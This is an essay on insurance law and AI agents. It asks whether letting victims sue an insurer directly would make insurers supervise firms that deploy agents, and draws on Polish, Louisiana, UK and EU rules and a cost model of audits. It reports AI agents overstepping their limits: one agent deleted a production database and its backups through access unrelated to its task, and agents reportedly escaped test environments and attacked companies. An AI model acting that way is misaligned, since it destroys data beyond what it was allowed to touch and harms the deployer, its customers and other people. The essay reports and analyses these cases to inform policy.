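# Whether direct claims against insurers would turn underwriters into overseers of AI agent deployments

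## Liability insurance, direct claims and AI agents

Liability insurance pays for harm that the insured does to other people. The insured pays a premium, which is fairly small and certain. If someone then claims damages, the insurer pays what the insured legally owes, up to a limit set in the policy, and usually pays the lawyers too. First-party insurance, such as fire or health cover, pays for the insured's own losses instead. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 per cent of all payments to victims of torts, the civil wrongs for which courts award damages.

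The victim, however, is not a party to the insurance contract. In many legal systems, including most American states, the victim must claim against whoever caused the harm, and cannot claim against the insurer until a judgment or settlement establishes what is owed, or until the insured becomes insolvent. Some statutes, most familiarly those covering road accidents, let the victim claim from the insurer without waiting, which is called a direct claim or, among lawyers, a direct action. The claim is based on the policy, and the policy limit normally caps it.

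An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as sending messages, changing records or making purchases, with little human supervision. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) described agents as a nascent technology with very limited commercial impact, but that description is now out of date. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reported that by August 2026 agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controlled test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction. It also reported that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording in response.

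If people harmed by an AI agent could claim directly from the insurer of the firm that deployed it, the insurer might start to supervise that firm. No legislature appears to have created a direct claim specifically for AI agents, so nobody has observed whether insurers would do this. Any answer has to rely on reasoning about incentives and on analogy with older kinds of insurance, chiefly motor, medical and environmental.

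### One deletion, six parties

Suppose a small firm does back-office work for other businesses, including a client that runs an online archive where many small traders keep their invoices and customer lists. The firm sets an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from the archive, and the client gives the agent a login. The agent mistakes the traders' records for duplicates and deletes them. The traders cannot bill their customers, and they spend weeks rebuilding their books.

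The traders are the victims. The small firm is the deployer, meaning the firm that puts an AI agent to work, and also the insured. A model developer built the AI model the agent runs on. An insurer sold the deployer its liability policy, and a reinsurer has agreed to bear part of the insurer's losses in return for part of the premium. The client may claim against the deployer for the damage to its archive, but the traders may also claim against the client for handing out so broad a login.

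Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, an American startup that provides software to rental businesses. Its coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access route unrelated to its task, and the deletion required no confirmation. The latest backups were in the same volume and were deleted too. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively halted business for some of PocketOS's clients, though the company eventually recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. In that case, the agent deleted the deployer's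 own database, and the deployer's customers were harmed because they relied on its software. The traders in the example are further removed, since they never dealt with the deployer.

That distance matters because a liability insurer owes nothing until somebody is legally liable. Weil and colleagues describe four routes to liability under American law. Negligence requires proof of carelessness. Products liability applies to commercial sellers of defective products. People who carry on abnormally dangerous activities are liable however careful they were. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, a rule that courts might extend to AI agents. Negligence looks the likeliest route for the traders, but it fits their case poorly because the general duty that Weil and colleagues describe is to prevent foreseeable physical injury, and a lost invoice is a financial loss. American courts are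 often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss between parties who have no contract.

Responsibility can also be divided among the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customized and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* points out. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. Even with a direct claim, the traders would have to show that the deployer owes them damages, and the example assumes from here on that they can.

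### Where the money goes

Without a direct claim, the traders sue the deployer. The deployer notifies its insurer, which appoints a lawyer and decides whether to fight or settle. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, note that policies for consumers and small businesses generally give the insurer exclusive control over defence and settlement, whereas large companies often run their own defence. The deployer pays any deductible, which is the first part of the loss. The insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit and collects the reinsurer's share. If the damages exceed the limit, the traders can pursue the deployer for the remainder, though it may be unable to pay. The insurer may then try to recover some of what it paid from the model developer, whose terms of service may well limit what it owes.

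In the ordinary case, the insurer already pays the traders and makes the decisions, although the deployer is the named defendant. In a direct claim, the traders sue the insurer, alone or together with the deployer. They must still prove that the deployer was liable, and they can collect up to the same limit. The reinsurer still deals only with the insurer.

The two arrangements differ most when a claim runs into problems. The deployer may have closed down, or may never have told its insurer about the deletion. It may also have broken a condition of the policy, which gives the insurer a policy defence, a reason in the contract for refusing to pay. Under the ordinary arrangement, any of these problems can leave the traders with a long wait or no payment. A direct claim shortens the wait, and some statutes also stop the insurer from using certain policy defences against victims. The insurer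 must then pay first and seek recourse afterwards by trying to recover the money from the deployer.

A direct claim helps a claimant only if the policy covers the loss. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, observes that cyber policies are written on the assumption that there is an intruder. When a firm's own agent deletes records with valid credentials, there is no attacker, so the policy may not cover the loss. If it doesn't, traders with a direct claim would have a clear right to sue the insurer, but the insurer would owe them nothing.

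### Two claims against an insurer

The direct claim is easy to confuse with a negligent-oversight claim, which has nearly the opposite effect on an insurer's willingness to get involved. Suppose the insurer had sent an engineer to review the deployer's agent before the accident, and the engineer had carelessly approved a login with power to delete everything. The traders might then sue the insurer for its own carelessness. That claim does not depend on the policy's promise to pay, so the policy limit does not cap what the insurer owes.

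Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, explains that under an old rule of American common law, anyone who undertakes a service that should reduce the risk to third parties must perform it with reasonable care, and that courts in many states have applied the rule to insurers' safety inspections. Some states have passed statutes that shield insurers from this liability. Under the traditional rule, an insurer that never inspects is not liable because it has not undertaken a service. Logue worries that the rule therefore discourages inspection.

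An insurer cannot avoid a direct claim by declining to inspect. It owes the traders the same sum whether it inspected well, badly or not at all, and inspection can only help it by preventing the loss. Baker and Swedloff make a related point about credibility: an insurer in effect posts a bond behind its safety advice, because it pays if a covered loss occurs, while a client who wants money from a consultant must prove negligence. If a legislature created a direct claim and kept the negligent-oversight claim, the first would encourage insurers to inspect and the second would discourage them.

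### Moral hazard and defendants who cannot pay

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else bears the loss. The uninsured deployer in the example has a good reason to spend a day narrowing the agent's permissions, since a mass deletion could ruin it. If it had a generous policy, the same work would mostly protect the insurer. Trout treats the policy limit as the main influence on the strength of this effect, and argues that the effect is typically stronger in liability insurance than in first-party insurance. A driver with excellent health cover still does not want a broken leg, but the deployer bears none of the traders' losses unless somebody makes it pay. In *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance*, Parsons adds that the problem in liability insurance extends beyond the policyholder. He also identifies what he calls claimant hazard, jurisprudential hazard and underwriting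 hazard, and holds that they contribute to insurers' difficulty with liability risks.

A defendant is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Liability then deters it much less, since a firm with few assets loses the same amount whether it causes ten or a hundred times as much damage as it can pay for. Insurance can restore some of the incentive to take care. Trout explains that a risk-based premium, which varies with the insured's measured risk or precautions, brings expected losses forward and spreads them over time, so the firm pays for its carelessness every year instead of escaping through bankruptcy. But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy cover against debts it would never pay, so Trout says this remedy needs a legal duty to insure. The direct claim is limited for the same reason, because the traders have no insurer to sue if the deployer has no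 policy.

### What an overseer would do

"Oversight" can mean almost anything, including a leaflet. Baker and Swedloff count seven ways in which liability insurers regulate their customers. Insurers charge more for riskier customers, and they underwrite, which means deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms. They write policies that leave part of the loss with the customer, handle the claims that come in, and advise on how to avoid the next one. Some also pay for safety research and teaching, or press governments for safety rules. Some of these happen after the harm, and others concern a whole industry. For the narrower question of whether an insurer oversees a particular deployer, five things would be visible to an outsider with access to the file:

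1. The insurer inspects before it grants cover. In the example it would test the agent or review its permissions, rather than accept a ticked box on a form.
2. It monitors during the policy period, for instance by requiring logs or notice when the deployer changes the model or gives the agent new access.
3. It varies the price with precautions, so that a deployer that keeps separate backups pays noticeably less than one that does not.
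4. It sets limits on what the agent may do, such as a condition that a person must approve any bulk deletion.
5. It can end the cover, or refuse to renew it, when the deployer ignores the first four, and it sometimes does.

An insurer that did only the third would create useful incentives, but it would hardly be an overseer. The test also measures conduct rather than results, so an insurer could do all five and still prevent no deletions if it inspected the wrong things.

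### Insurance as private regulation, and the objection

The best-known argument that insurers would act this way comes from *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012). A condensed version published by the Cato Institute gives two reasons why an insurer wants its customers to be safe. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win business from its rivals. And once the customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money on every covered loss that is avoided. Insurers also know things that their customers do not. The deployer in the example may see one mass deletion in its lifetime, while an insurer with thousands of similar customers would see many and could learn which precautions worked.

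Ben-Shahar and Logue note that car insurers have given discounts, often of 20 per cent, for an anti-theft transmitter, and that the industry pays for an institute that crash-tests new cars. Pollution insurers have sent engineers to examine how landfills handle waste. They conclude that insurance can reduce moral hazard, and that private insurers sometimes regulate conduct better than government does.

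Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two scholars of insurance law, named this the "regulation thesis" in order to argue against it. Their central objection is that insurers' safety measures may only offset some of the carelessness that insurance itself causes. To use invented figures, if a group of uninsured firms would cause 100 accidents a year, insurance might make them careless enough to cause 130, and the insurers' deductibles, conditions and inspections might then bring the number down to 110, still 10 more than without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz regard this as damage control, and they think insurers face serious obstacles to getting below 100. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and is broadly hopeful about the idea, lists the critics' evidence that insurers have underpriced risks to gain market share, failed to coordinate with one another, and even encouraged customers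 to avoid liability by box-checking or hiding information.

Direct claims should be compared with a world that already has insurance, which is a different baseline and an easier one to beat. A rule that lowered harm from 110 to 105 would be an improvement even if Abraham and Schwarcz were right about everything else. But their doubts about insurers' ability and willingness to regulate still apply in full, and Logue, who helped develop the regulation thesis, partly supports them. He concedes that insurers do "surprisingly little" direct regulation, by which he means inspecting a customer's activities and telling it what to change.

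Insurers with money at stake do not always try to control the risks they cover. Baker and Swedloff draw on research from 2005 to 2010 into the insurance that American public companies buy for their directors and officers against shareholder lawsuits. The insurers did not make cover conditional on any commitment to prevent losses, and they gave no discounts for specific precautions. One senior figure in the business recalled drawing up detailed safety recommendations for a customer, who sent them back and did not want them in its files. The researchers' preferred explanation was that executives were buying the policy with shareholders' money and did not want an insurer interfering with their freedom. The owner of a five-person firm, who pays the premium herself, might welcome advice that lowered it, but a large corporation that deploys thousands of agents seems more likely to respond as that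 customer did.

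## When a victim may sue the insurer

Legislatures differ on when a victim may sue an insurer directly. In Poland, anyone harmed by an insured person can do so. In Britain, outside motor insurance, the victim usually has to wait until the insured is insolvent. The difference may affect how closely an insurer watches its customers, because the Polish rule exposes it to direct claims after any covered accident, even if the customer is solvent.

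### A claim open to every victim

Article 822 of the Polish Civil Code lets a victim claim directly from the insurer under any liability insurance, compulsory or not. Wójtowicz (2025), in *Actio Directa as an Element of the Polish and European System*, explains that the victim can claim from the wrongdoer, the insurer or both at once, but cannot collect the same damages twice. The victim still has to show that the insured is legally liable, and the insured's liability determines the amount. Polish courts regard the claim as the victim's own right, independent of anything the insured might demand under the policy. Sweden introduced a direct claim in 1927 and Norway in 1930.

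The Wisconsin Legislature has kept a comparable rule for negligence. An insurer that covers a careless person is liable to the victim up to the policy limit, whether or not a court has found the insured liable. State courts apply the rule to any accident in Wisconsin, even if the insurer issued the policy elsewhere, but not to claims for breach of contract. In the example of the deleted archive, if a court accepted that lost records are an injury to property, the traders could sue the deployer's insurer over the deployer's negligence, although they never dealt with the deployer. Oddly, the client that hired the deployer could not use the same rule to enforce its contract.

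An insurer that pays a covered claim normally cannot recover the money from its own customer, who bought the policy to avoid paying. The insurer can pursue others who share the blame, such as a model developer. Wisconsin makes an exception in employers' liability insurance. If the employer broke a safety condition in the policy, the insurer must still pay the injured person but can then demand reimbursement from the employer.

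Until August 2024, Louisiana gave victims a broad right to sue insurers directly, rooted in a 1918 statute. A victim could sue the insurer and the insured together in almost any injury case, and could sue the insurer alone in a few situations, such as when the insured was insolvent. The policy's terms and limits still applied. Judges also had to tell the jury at the start and end of the trial that insurance covered the damages (Phelps Dunbar, *Louisiana Direct Action Statute Amendments Impact Rights Against Insurers and Procedural Rules*, 2024).

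### Louisiana's reversal

The bill that ended this arrangement passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the House by 97 to 0. The governor signed it on 23 May 2024 and it took effect on 1 August, according to the official record of the Louisiana Legislature's *HB337* (2024). Under the resulting law, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 275* (2024), a victim has no direct claim unless at least one of seven exceptions applies:

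1. The insured has filed for bankruptcy, or somebody has begun bankruptcy proceedings against it.
2. The insured is insolvent.
3. The victim has tried and failed to serve court papers on the insured, or the insured does not answer or defend the case within 180 days of receiving them.
4. The claim is between parent and child, or between spouses.
5. The insurer is an uninsured motorist carrier, which covers people against injury by drivers who have no insurance.
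6. The insured has died.
7. The insurer denies cover, or defends the case while reserving the right to deny it. The victim can then sue only to establish whether the policy covers the claim.

In every other case the victim sues the insured. Once the victim has a judgment or settlement, any party can ask the court to add the insurer so that the victim can enforce it against the insurer, unless the insurer is disputing cover. The insurer therefore usually still pays, but it stays out of the trial. The lawsuit's title cannot name the insurer, and the court generally cannot mention insurance to the jury. The state's supreme court held in February 2026, in *E S & H, Inc. v. Brian Triche and Bernard Triche, Jr* (reproduced by FindLaw), that a plaintiff may still name the insurer in the body of the petition, provided the jury never sees it.

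Supporters of the Louisiana reform bill argued mainly about premiums. Wilson, in *Louisiana Direct Action Reform Bill Awaits Landry’s Signature*, quotes the sponsor, Representative Jack McFarland, on people who owned a single truck and were "losing their livelihoods". Senator Alan Seabaugh told a committee that insurers which stayed out of Louisiana had named the statute as one of their reasons. In Insurance Journal's *Louisiana Lawmakers Pass Auto Insurance Reform Bills to Boost Market Competition* (2024), one insurance agent wanted juries to work out the loss without knowing that a $2.5 million policy was available. Another said that the number of motor insurers they dealt with had fallen from eleven or twelve to five in ten years. The state's insurance commissioner, Tim Temple, said that Louisiana was one of only three states that allowed victims to name the insurer at the start of a lawsuit.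 LAMMICO, a medical liability insurer, argues in its *Direct Action Statute* that naming the insurer encourages juries to award damages.

The Louisiana Association for Justice objected that victims would need two trials, one against the insured and another against the insurer. McFarland replied that the Senate's amendments had dealt with this. Nobody in either news account argues that the direct claim had made insurers supervise trucking firms more closely, or that ending it would make them stop.

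Private motor premiums then fell by an average of 5.8 per cent in 2025, after rising every year from 2021 to 2024. CollisionWeek's *Louisiana Auto Insurance Rates Fell 5.8% in 2025 as Accident Frequency Declined* (2026) reports that the state insurance department attributed the fall largely to fewer accidents. Premiums for commercial motor insurance, the kind McFarland's truckers buy, did not fall. Temple said in February 2026 that commercial rates "remain high" (KEDM, 2026), and they were still rising in June, according to Gallinaro's *Louisiana drivers seeing a decline in insurance premiums* (2026).

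The insurance industry gives legal reform some of the credit. Triple-I's *Louisiana Insurance Reforms Begin to Deliver Rate Relief* (2026) points to fewer accidents and to "early benefits" from legislation, but it does not single out Act 275. Lawmakers had changed several other rules at about the same time. A separate bill in the 2024 package tied damages for medical treatment more closely to what the victim's care had cost. The Louisiana Department of Insurance's *2025 Legislative Session Recap* (2025) describes another law that limits what people can recover for accidents that were mostly their own fault. Temple told Louisiana Radio Network in February 2026 that the 2025 reforms had not yet taken effect. The commissioner in office at the time of an earlier reform, in 2020, predicted that it would lower motor premiums, but Consumer Federation of America's *After Tort Reform Failure, Time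 for Real Insurance Reform* (2021) reported that they rose 2 per cent the following year.

None of these sources isolates the effect of Act 275 on premiums or reports whether insurers changed how they inspect or supervise customers. There were fewer accidents after the repeal, whereas one might expect more if direct claims had been making insurers prevent accidents. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the figures concern private drivers, whom insurers hardly supervise, and because accident rates change for many other reasons.

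The repeal also showed how easily a legislature can take such a right away. Louisiana's supreme court held in 2013 that the statute gave victims only a procedure for enforcing a claim they already had against the insured, and under Louisiana law procedural changes can apply to accidents that have already happened. Kayla Davis and Genesis Schaper sued over a collision on 12 May 2024, but did not file until September. In July 2026 the Louisiana Second Circuit Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the removal of the trucking company's insurer, Sentry, from their case. *Louisiana court applies amended law, dismisses Sentry from suit* (Santiago, 2026) explains that the result depended on the filing date, not on fault. Courts have disagreed about victims who sued before August 2024. Wright's *Prospective or Retroactive* describes one federal court that dismissed the insurer from such a case and another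 that kept the insurer in because filing the suit had turned the procedure into a protected right. A legislature that wanted insurers to invest in supervising AI agents over several years would do better to write the direct claim as a substantive right from the start.

### Waiting for insolvency

Louisiana's first two exceptions resemble the main British rule. Under the UK's *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010*, the insured's rights against its insurer pass to the victim when the insured goes bankrupt, enters administration or liquidation, or dissolves. The victim can then sue the insurer, with or without the insured, and ask the court to declare in that one action that the insured is liable and that the insurer must pay. The insurer pays nothing until the victim has established that the insured was liable and how much it owed.

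According to CMS's *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010* (2023), the Act came into force on 1 August 2016 and replaced a 1930 statute. The victim no longer has to establish the insured's liability before suing the insurer. Howes Percival's *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 is good news for creditors* reports that the Act also removed some of the insurer's defences and made it easier to find out what cover the insured had.

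The victim takes over the insured's position, including most of its weaknesses. The insurer owes the victim no more than it would have owed the insured, and can deduct anything the insured owes under the policy, such as an unpaid premium. To recover damages above that amount, the victim must claim against the insolvent firm alongside its other creditors. The insurer may try to recover its payment from others who share responsibility, but a claim against its own customer is worth little once that customer is insolvent.

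This rule applies when the traders in the deletion example would most need help, since a small firm that has just destroyed a client's archive may not survive. The effect on the insurer is modest. It must still pay the claim if its customer collapses, but it pays no more than it had already promised.

### Compulsory cover on the roads

Article 18 of the EU Motor Insurance Directive requires every member state to give the victim of a road accident a direct claim against the insurer of the vehicle that caused it. The victim does not have to wait for a judgment or for the driver's insolvency. The right works well because the law also requires drivers to insure and sets minimum amounts of cover, so there is usually an insurer to claim from. Where there is none, Polish law lets the victim claim from an insurance guarantee fund in certain cases. Italy also allows direct claims under medical liability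 insurance, and American federal law allows them under the financial guarantees that ship operators must hold against oil spills.

A Polish dispute described by Wójtowicz tested how far national law could limit a victim's right against the insurer. Polish courts had long allowed owners of damaged cars to claim the estimated cost of repair from the other driver's insurer, even if they had sold the car without repairing it. A Warsaw court objected that this overcompensated the owners at the expense of other policyholders, whose premiums rose to cover the cost. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a country may restrict victims to compensation in money, but may not calculate it so that the insurer pays less than the driver owes. A similar concern about premiums led Louisiana's legislators to act, but the directive left Poland less room to do so.

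The insurer can sometimes recover its payment from the driver. Polish law allows this when the driver caused the damage intentionally, was drunk or drugged, had obtained the vehicle through a crime, had no licence or fled the scene. Wójtowicz reports that Polish scholars see this right partly as a penalty and a deterrent, but mainly as a way to pay the victim without protecting a driver who does not deserve it.

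### The insurer as first payer

Under all the rules so far, the victim must prove that some person or firm was legally liable. The UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* removes most of that task. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the damage, and the victim does not have to show that a driver or manufacturer was careless. The vehicle need only have partly caused the accident. The insured person can claim too, which makes sense if they were in the car but not driving it.

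The Act covers death, personal injury and property damage. It caps the insurer's liability for property damage in each accident at the limit set by the rules on compulsory motor insurance, and excludes damage to the vehicle itself, goods it was carrying for payment and anything in the insured person's custody or control. The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if the accident happened entirely because that person carelessly let the vehicle drive itself when that was inappropriate.

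The insurer can otherwise avoid liability in only two situations, both involving software. The policy may exclude liability to an insured person who altered the software in a way the policy prohibits, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. These exclusions apply only to insured people. If failure to install the update leads to a pedestrian being injured, the insurer pays the pedestrian and can then recover the money from the insured person responsible, as far as the policy allows.

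Once a judgment or agreement has fixed how much the insurer owes the victim, the insurer can claim against anyone else who would have been liable, such as the manufacturer. If it recovers more than it paid, the victim receives the difference. The victim therefore gets paid without having to work out whether a sensor, a software update or a human caused the crash. The insurer, which has more money and expertise, argues that question with the manufacturer.

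The 2018 Act is a useful model for drafting, but it offers little evidence about how insurers behave when they have to pay first. It applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The provision creating that list has been in force since 21 April 2021, but ministers had not listed any vehicles by the time Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for an authorisation system to replace the list.

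### Adapting these rules to AI agents

If a legislature copied each design for AI agents, and the deployer's policy covered the traders' loss, the traders would be in the following positions.

| Design | When the traders could claim | What they would have to prove | Most they could collect | Whom the insurer could pursue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General right, as in Poland | At once | The deployer is liable | The policy limit | Others who share liability |
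| Right tied to compulsory cover, as on EU roads | At once | The deployer is liable | The policy limit, which could not be below a legal minimum | Others who share liability, and the deployer for listed kinds of misconduct |
| Right on insolvency, as in the UK | Once the deployer is insolvent or dissolved | The deployer is liable, and for how much | What the insurer would have owed the deployer | Others who share liability |
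| Insurer as first payer, as for UK automated vehicles | At once | The agent caused the damage while working by itself | A cap in the statute for property damage | The developer or anyone else liable, and the deployer over prohibited changes or missed updates |

A faithful copy of the 2018 Act would probably give the traders nothing, although the last row looks best for them. Lost invoices are not an injury and, on most views, are not damage to property. Even if a court treated the records as property, the Act excludes property in the insured's control, and the deployer arguably controlled the records when its agent deleted them. Anyone drafting a law for agents would have to decide afresh which losses it covers, because agents mostly handle data and money.

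The legislature would also have to decide whether to make insurance compulsory, since deployers with too few assets to pay a judgment have little reason to buy it voluntarily. Motor insurance is fairly easy to enforce because every car has a number plate and a registered keeper, but a business can start using an agent in an afternoon with a credit card. A duty to insure might work if it applied only to agents with certain powers, such as making payments or deleting other people's records, and if firms granting those powers had to check for a policy first. Without a guarantee fund, the victims of deployers who ignored the duty would still go unpaid.

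Even where a policy exists, victims have to find out who issued it. After a road accident, they can trace the insurer from a number plate. The traders would see only that somebody using the client's login had deleted their records. They would have to ask the client which firm was responsible, then ask that firm who insured it. Defendants may be unwilling to help. In one case before the Louisiana Court of Appeal (2025), the plaintiff's side complained that the defendants had refused to identify their liability insurer before the lawsuit. A statute could require deployers to name their insurer on request, or to record it in a public register.

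A law allowing direct claims would also have to settle which insurer pays first. The deployer, the model developer and the client that supplied the login may each have liability insurance, and each insurer has a reason to argue that another should pay. The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the vehicle's insurer pay first. The equivalent for agents would be the deployer's insurer, which is also best placed to ask about permissions and backups. If the developer's insurer had to pay first, it would have more reason to examine the model and less to examine how any particular firm was using it.

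The insurer's right to recover from others would need similar care. An insurer that only takes over the deployer's rights is bound by any liability limit in the developer's terms of service. Under the 2018 Act, anyone liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent. An insurer using the traders' claim might avoid the limit, because the traders never agreed to those terms, but only if the developer owed them damages.

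Causation is harder to establish for agents than for cars. The 2018 Act applies when nobody is controlling the vehicle and nobody needs to monitor it. Many deployers have an employee approve some of an agent's actions, and a rule with the same wording might not cover an agent that needs monitoring, even if it gets little. More than one company may also contribute to an accident, as in the PocketOS deletion. If partial causation were enough, the victim could claim from one insurer, which could dispute responsibility with the other companies later. The victim would still need the agent's logs, so the statute would have to make deployers keep them and hand them over.

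A single mistake can also harm many people, who may together be owed more than the policy limit. Wisconsin's statute does not tell insurers how to divide the limit among victims, and a court there held in 2018 that it does not require equal proportions. Under a rule like that, the traders who settled first could leave too little for the rest.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles some of these questions for a different defendant, the manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A court can presume that a defect caused the harm if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. However, only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes the loss of data used for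 professional purposes, which rules out the traders' invoices. It also leaves direct claims against the manufacturer's insurer to national law. If a defective agent destroyed a Polish consumer's family photographs, the consumer could therefore use Article 822 to sue the developer's insurer, but a consumer in a country with no general direct claim might have to sue the developer itself.

When an accident crosses borders, the Rome II Regulation determines which country's law applies to claims that do not arise from a contract. Under *Article 18*, as reproduced by IPPT, a victim can claim directly from the insurer if either the law governing the liability or the law governing the insurance contract allows it. The law governing the liability is usually that of the country where the damage occurred. An insurer in a country that does not generally allow direct claims could therefore face one from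 traders in Warsaw if its customer's AI agent deleted their records. A court would first have to decide whether the damage occurred in Warsaw or where the server was.

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI. Parliament's draft would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance, but it gave victims no claim against the insurer. In 2022, the Commission instead proposed a directive that would have made fault easier to prove, without requiring insurance. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

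## How a direct claim changes an insurer's reasons to prevent harm

An insurer loses money only on the accidents it pays for. If the deployer in the deletion example closes down and the traders give up, the deletion costs the insurer nothing, so the insurer had no financial reason to help prevent it. A direct claim gives insurers more reason to prevent harm if it makes them pay for losses they would otherwise escape. The size of the effect depends on how many losses they escape now.

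### When an audit pays for itself

Suppose an insurer is thinking of sending an engineer to check a deployer's permissions, backups and logs. The audit will save it some money on claims. The saving is larger if accidents are likely, if the audit removes much of the risk, and if each accident is expensive, although damage above the policy limit makes no difference because the insurer never pays for it. The saving also depends on how often the insurer would really have paid. In symbols, the audit is worth buying when

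*t* × *r* × *q* × min(*L*, *K*) > *c*

where *q* is the probability of a harmful accident in a given year, *L* is the loss, *K* is the policy limit, and min(*L*, *K*) is whichever of the two is smaller. The audit costs *c* and cuts the risk by a proportion *r*. Finally, *t* is the share of valid losses that the insurer ends up paying, a valid loss being one that the deployer legally owes and the policy covers. A direct claim works mainly by raising *t*.

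The following figures are invented. A deployer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and a $20,000 audit would cut that risk by a quarter. The insurer pays 70 per cent of valid losses without direct claims and 95 per cent with them.

| Situation | Policy limit | *t* | Expected yearly payout before the audit | Yearly saving from the audit | Worth $20,000 to the insurer? |
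|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct claim | $5 million | 0.70 | $70,000 | $17,500 | No |
| Direct claim | $5 million | 0.95 | $95,000 | $23,750 | Yes |
| Direct claim, low limit | $1 million | 0.95 | $19,000 | $4,750 | No |

The audit prevents an average of $25,000 of harm a year, so it is worth its price to society in all three cases. The insurer buys it only when its own savings exceed that price, which requires *t* to be above 0.80 with a $5 million limit. In the last row, the policy limit is too low for the insurer to buy the audit, since even an insurer that paid every valid claim would save only $5,000.

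With these figures, the direct claim changes the insurer's decision only for audits priced between $17,500 and $23,750. The insurer would buy a $15,000 audit without the direct claim and refuse a $24,000 audit even with it. The $20,000 example may therefore make the direct claim look more decisive than it is.

The insurer could also charge more without auditing the deployer, but competition gives it some reason to audit as well. An insurer that audits expects to pay $91,250 for the audit and the remaining claims, so it can undercut a rival that does not audit and expects to pay $95,000. Even then, the deployer's premium has to cover about $21,000 more than before the law changed. Overheads may widen the gap, since administrative costs take 30 to 40 per cent of the premium in most insurance markets (Franzoni 2026, *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*). Some deployers would drop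 their cover at the higher price unless insurance were compulsory.

### Losses that insurers escape now

When a deployer is solvent and has a valid policy, its insurer normally pays already, so a direct claim hardly changes what the insurer owes. In the example, raising *t* from 0.95 to 0.97 would add just $500 to the audit's yearly saving. This small effect is the main reason to doubt that direct claims would turn insurers into overseers.

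*On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, by the Harvard economist Shavell (2000), puts liability insurers' share of American tort payments at 93.5 per cent for 1990, which gives the doubt some support. However, *t* is a share of what victims were owed, and this figure counts only what they received, so it leaves out victims who received nothing.

Many injured people never claim. Siegelman and Parchomovsky (2020), in *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds*, cite a study of 1,047 hospital patients, of whom 185 suffered a serious adverse event and only 13 sought compensation. Some of the 185 would have had no valid claim, because an adverse event can happen without carelessness. But if it is common for so few victims to claim, insurers avoid more losses because victims don't claim than because of any rule about whom they can sue. A direct claim would help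 only if it persuaded more victims that claiming was worth the trouble.

*Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1995) gives three reasons why victims of environmental disasters who claim often go unpaid: nobody can identify the polluter, the polluter's insurance is inadequate or invalid, or the polluter is insolvent. The same problems could arise with AI agents, and a direct claim deals with some of them much better than others.

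A direct claim helps most when the deployer is insolvent or no longer exists. If victims must first win a judgment against the deployer, they may have nobody to sue, or the lawsuit may cost more than they expect to recover. In these cases *t* could be very low, and a direct claim could raise it a lot. But Britain already lets victims claim from an insolvent firm's insurer, so a general right to claim directly would add less there than in a country with no such rule.

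A foreign deployer presents a similar problem. Traders in Warsaw may struggle to bring a firm on another continent to court, or to collect from it if they win. According to Lloyd's List's *Third-party rights of direct action against liability insurers in Norway*, a victim in Norway can claim from the insurer without first establishing the insured's liability. This helps if the insurer has an office or assets nearby, but much less if it is as remote as its customer. A direct claim does not help traders who cannot find out who deployed the agent.

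A policy's wording can also keep *t* low. An insurer might promise only to reimburse damages the deployer has already paid. A bankrupt deployer will never pay them, so the insurer will never owe anything. If the statute overrode this clause, a direct claim would raise *t* from near zero for these losses.

Louisiana's repeal kept the direct claim for insolvent and unreachable defendants, so it removed the claim mainly where *t* was already high. On this model, the repeal should have made little difference to insurers' interest in prevention, so the fall in accidents afterwards is even weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears.

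Many of the deployers most likely to disappear will be small firms, which probably buy low policy limits, and a low limit reduces what the insurer gains by preventing harm. Suppose a direct claim raised *t* from 0.30 to 0.95 for a small deployer with a $1 million limit and the same risk as before. The audit's value to the insurer would more than triple, from $1,500 to $4,750, but the insurer still would not spend $20,000 on it. It might pay $3,000 for an automated check of the agent's permissions. Direct claims against the insurers of small firms therefore seem more likely to lead to cheap standard checks than to visits from engineers.

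### What the formula leaves out

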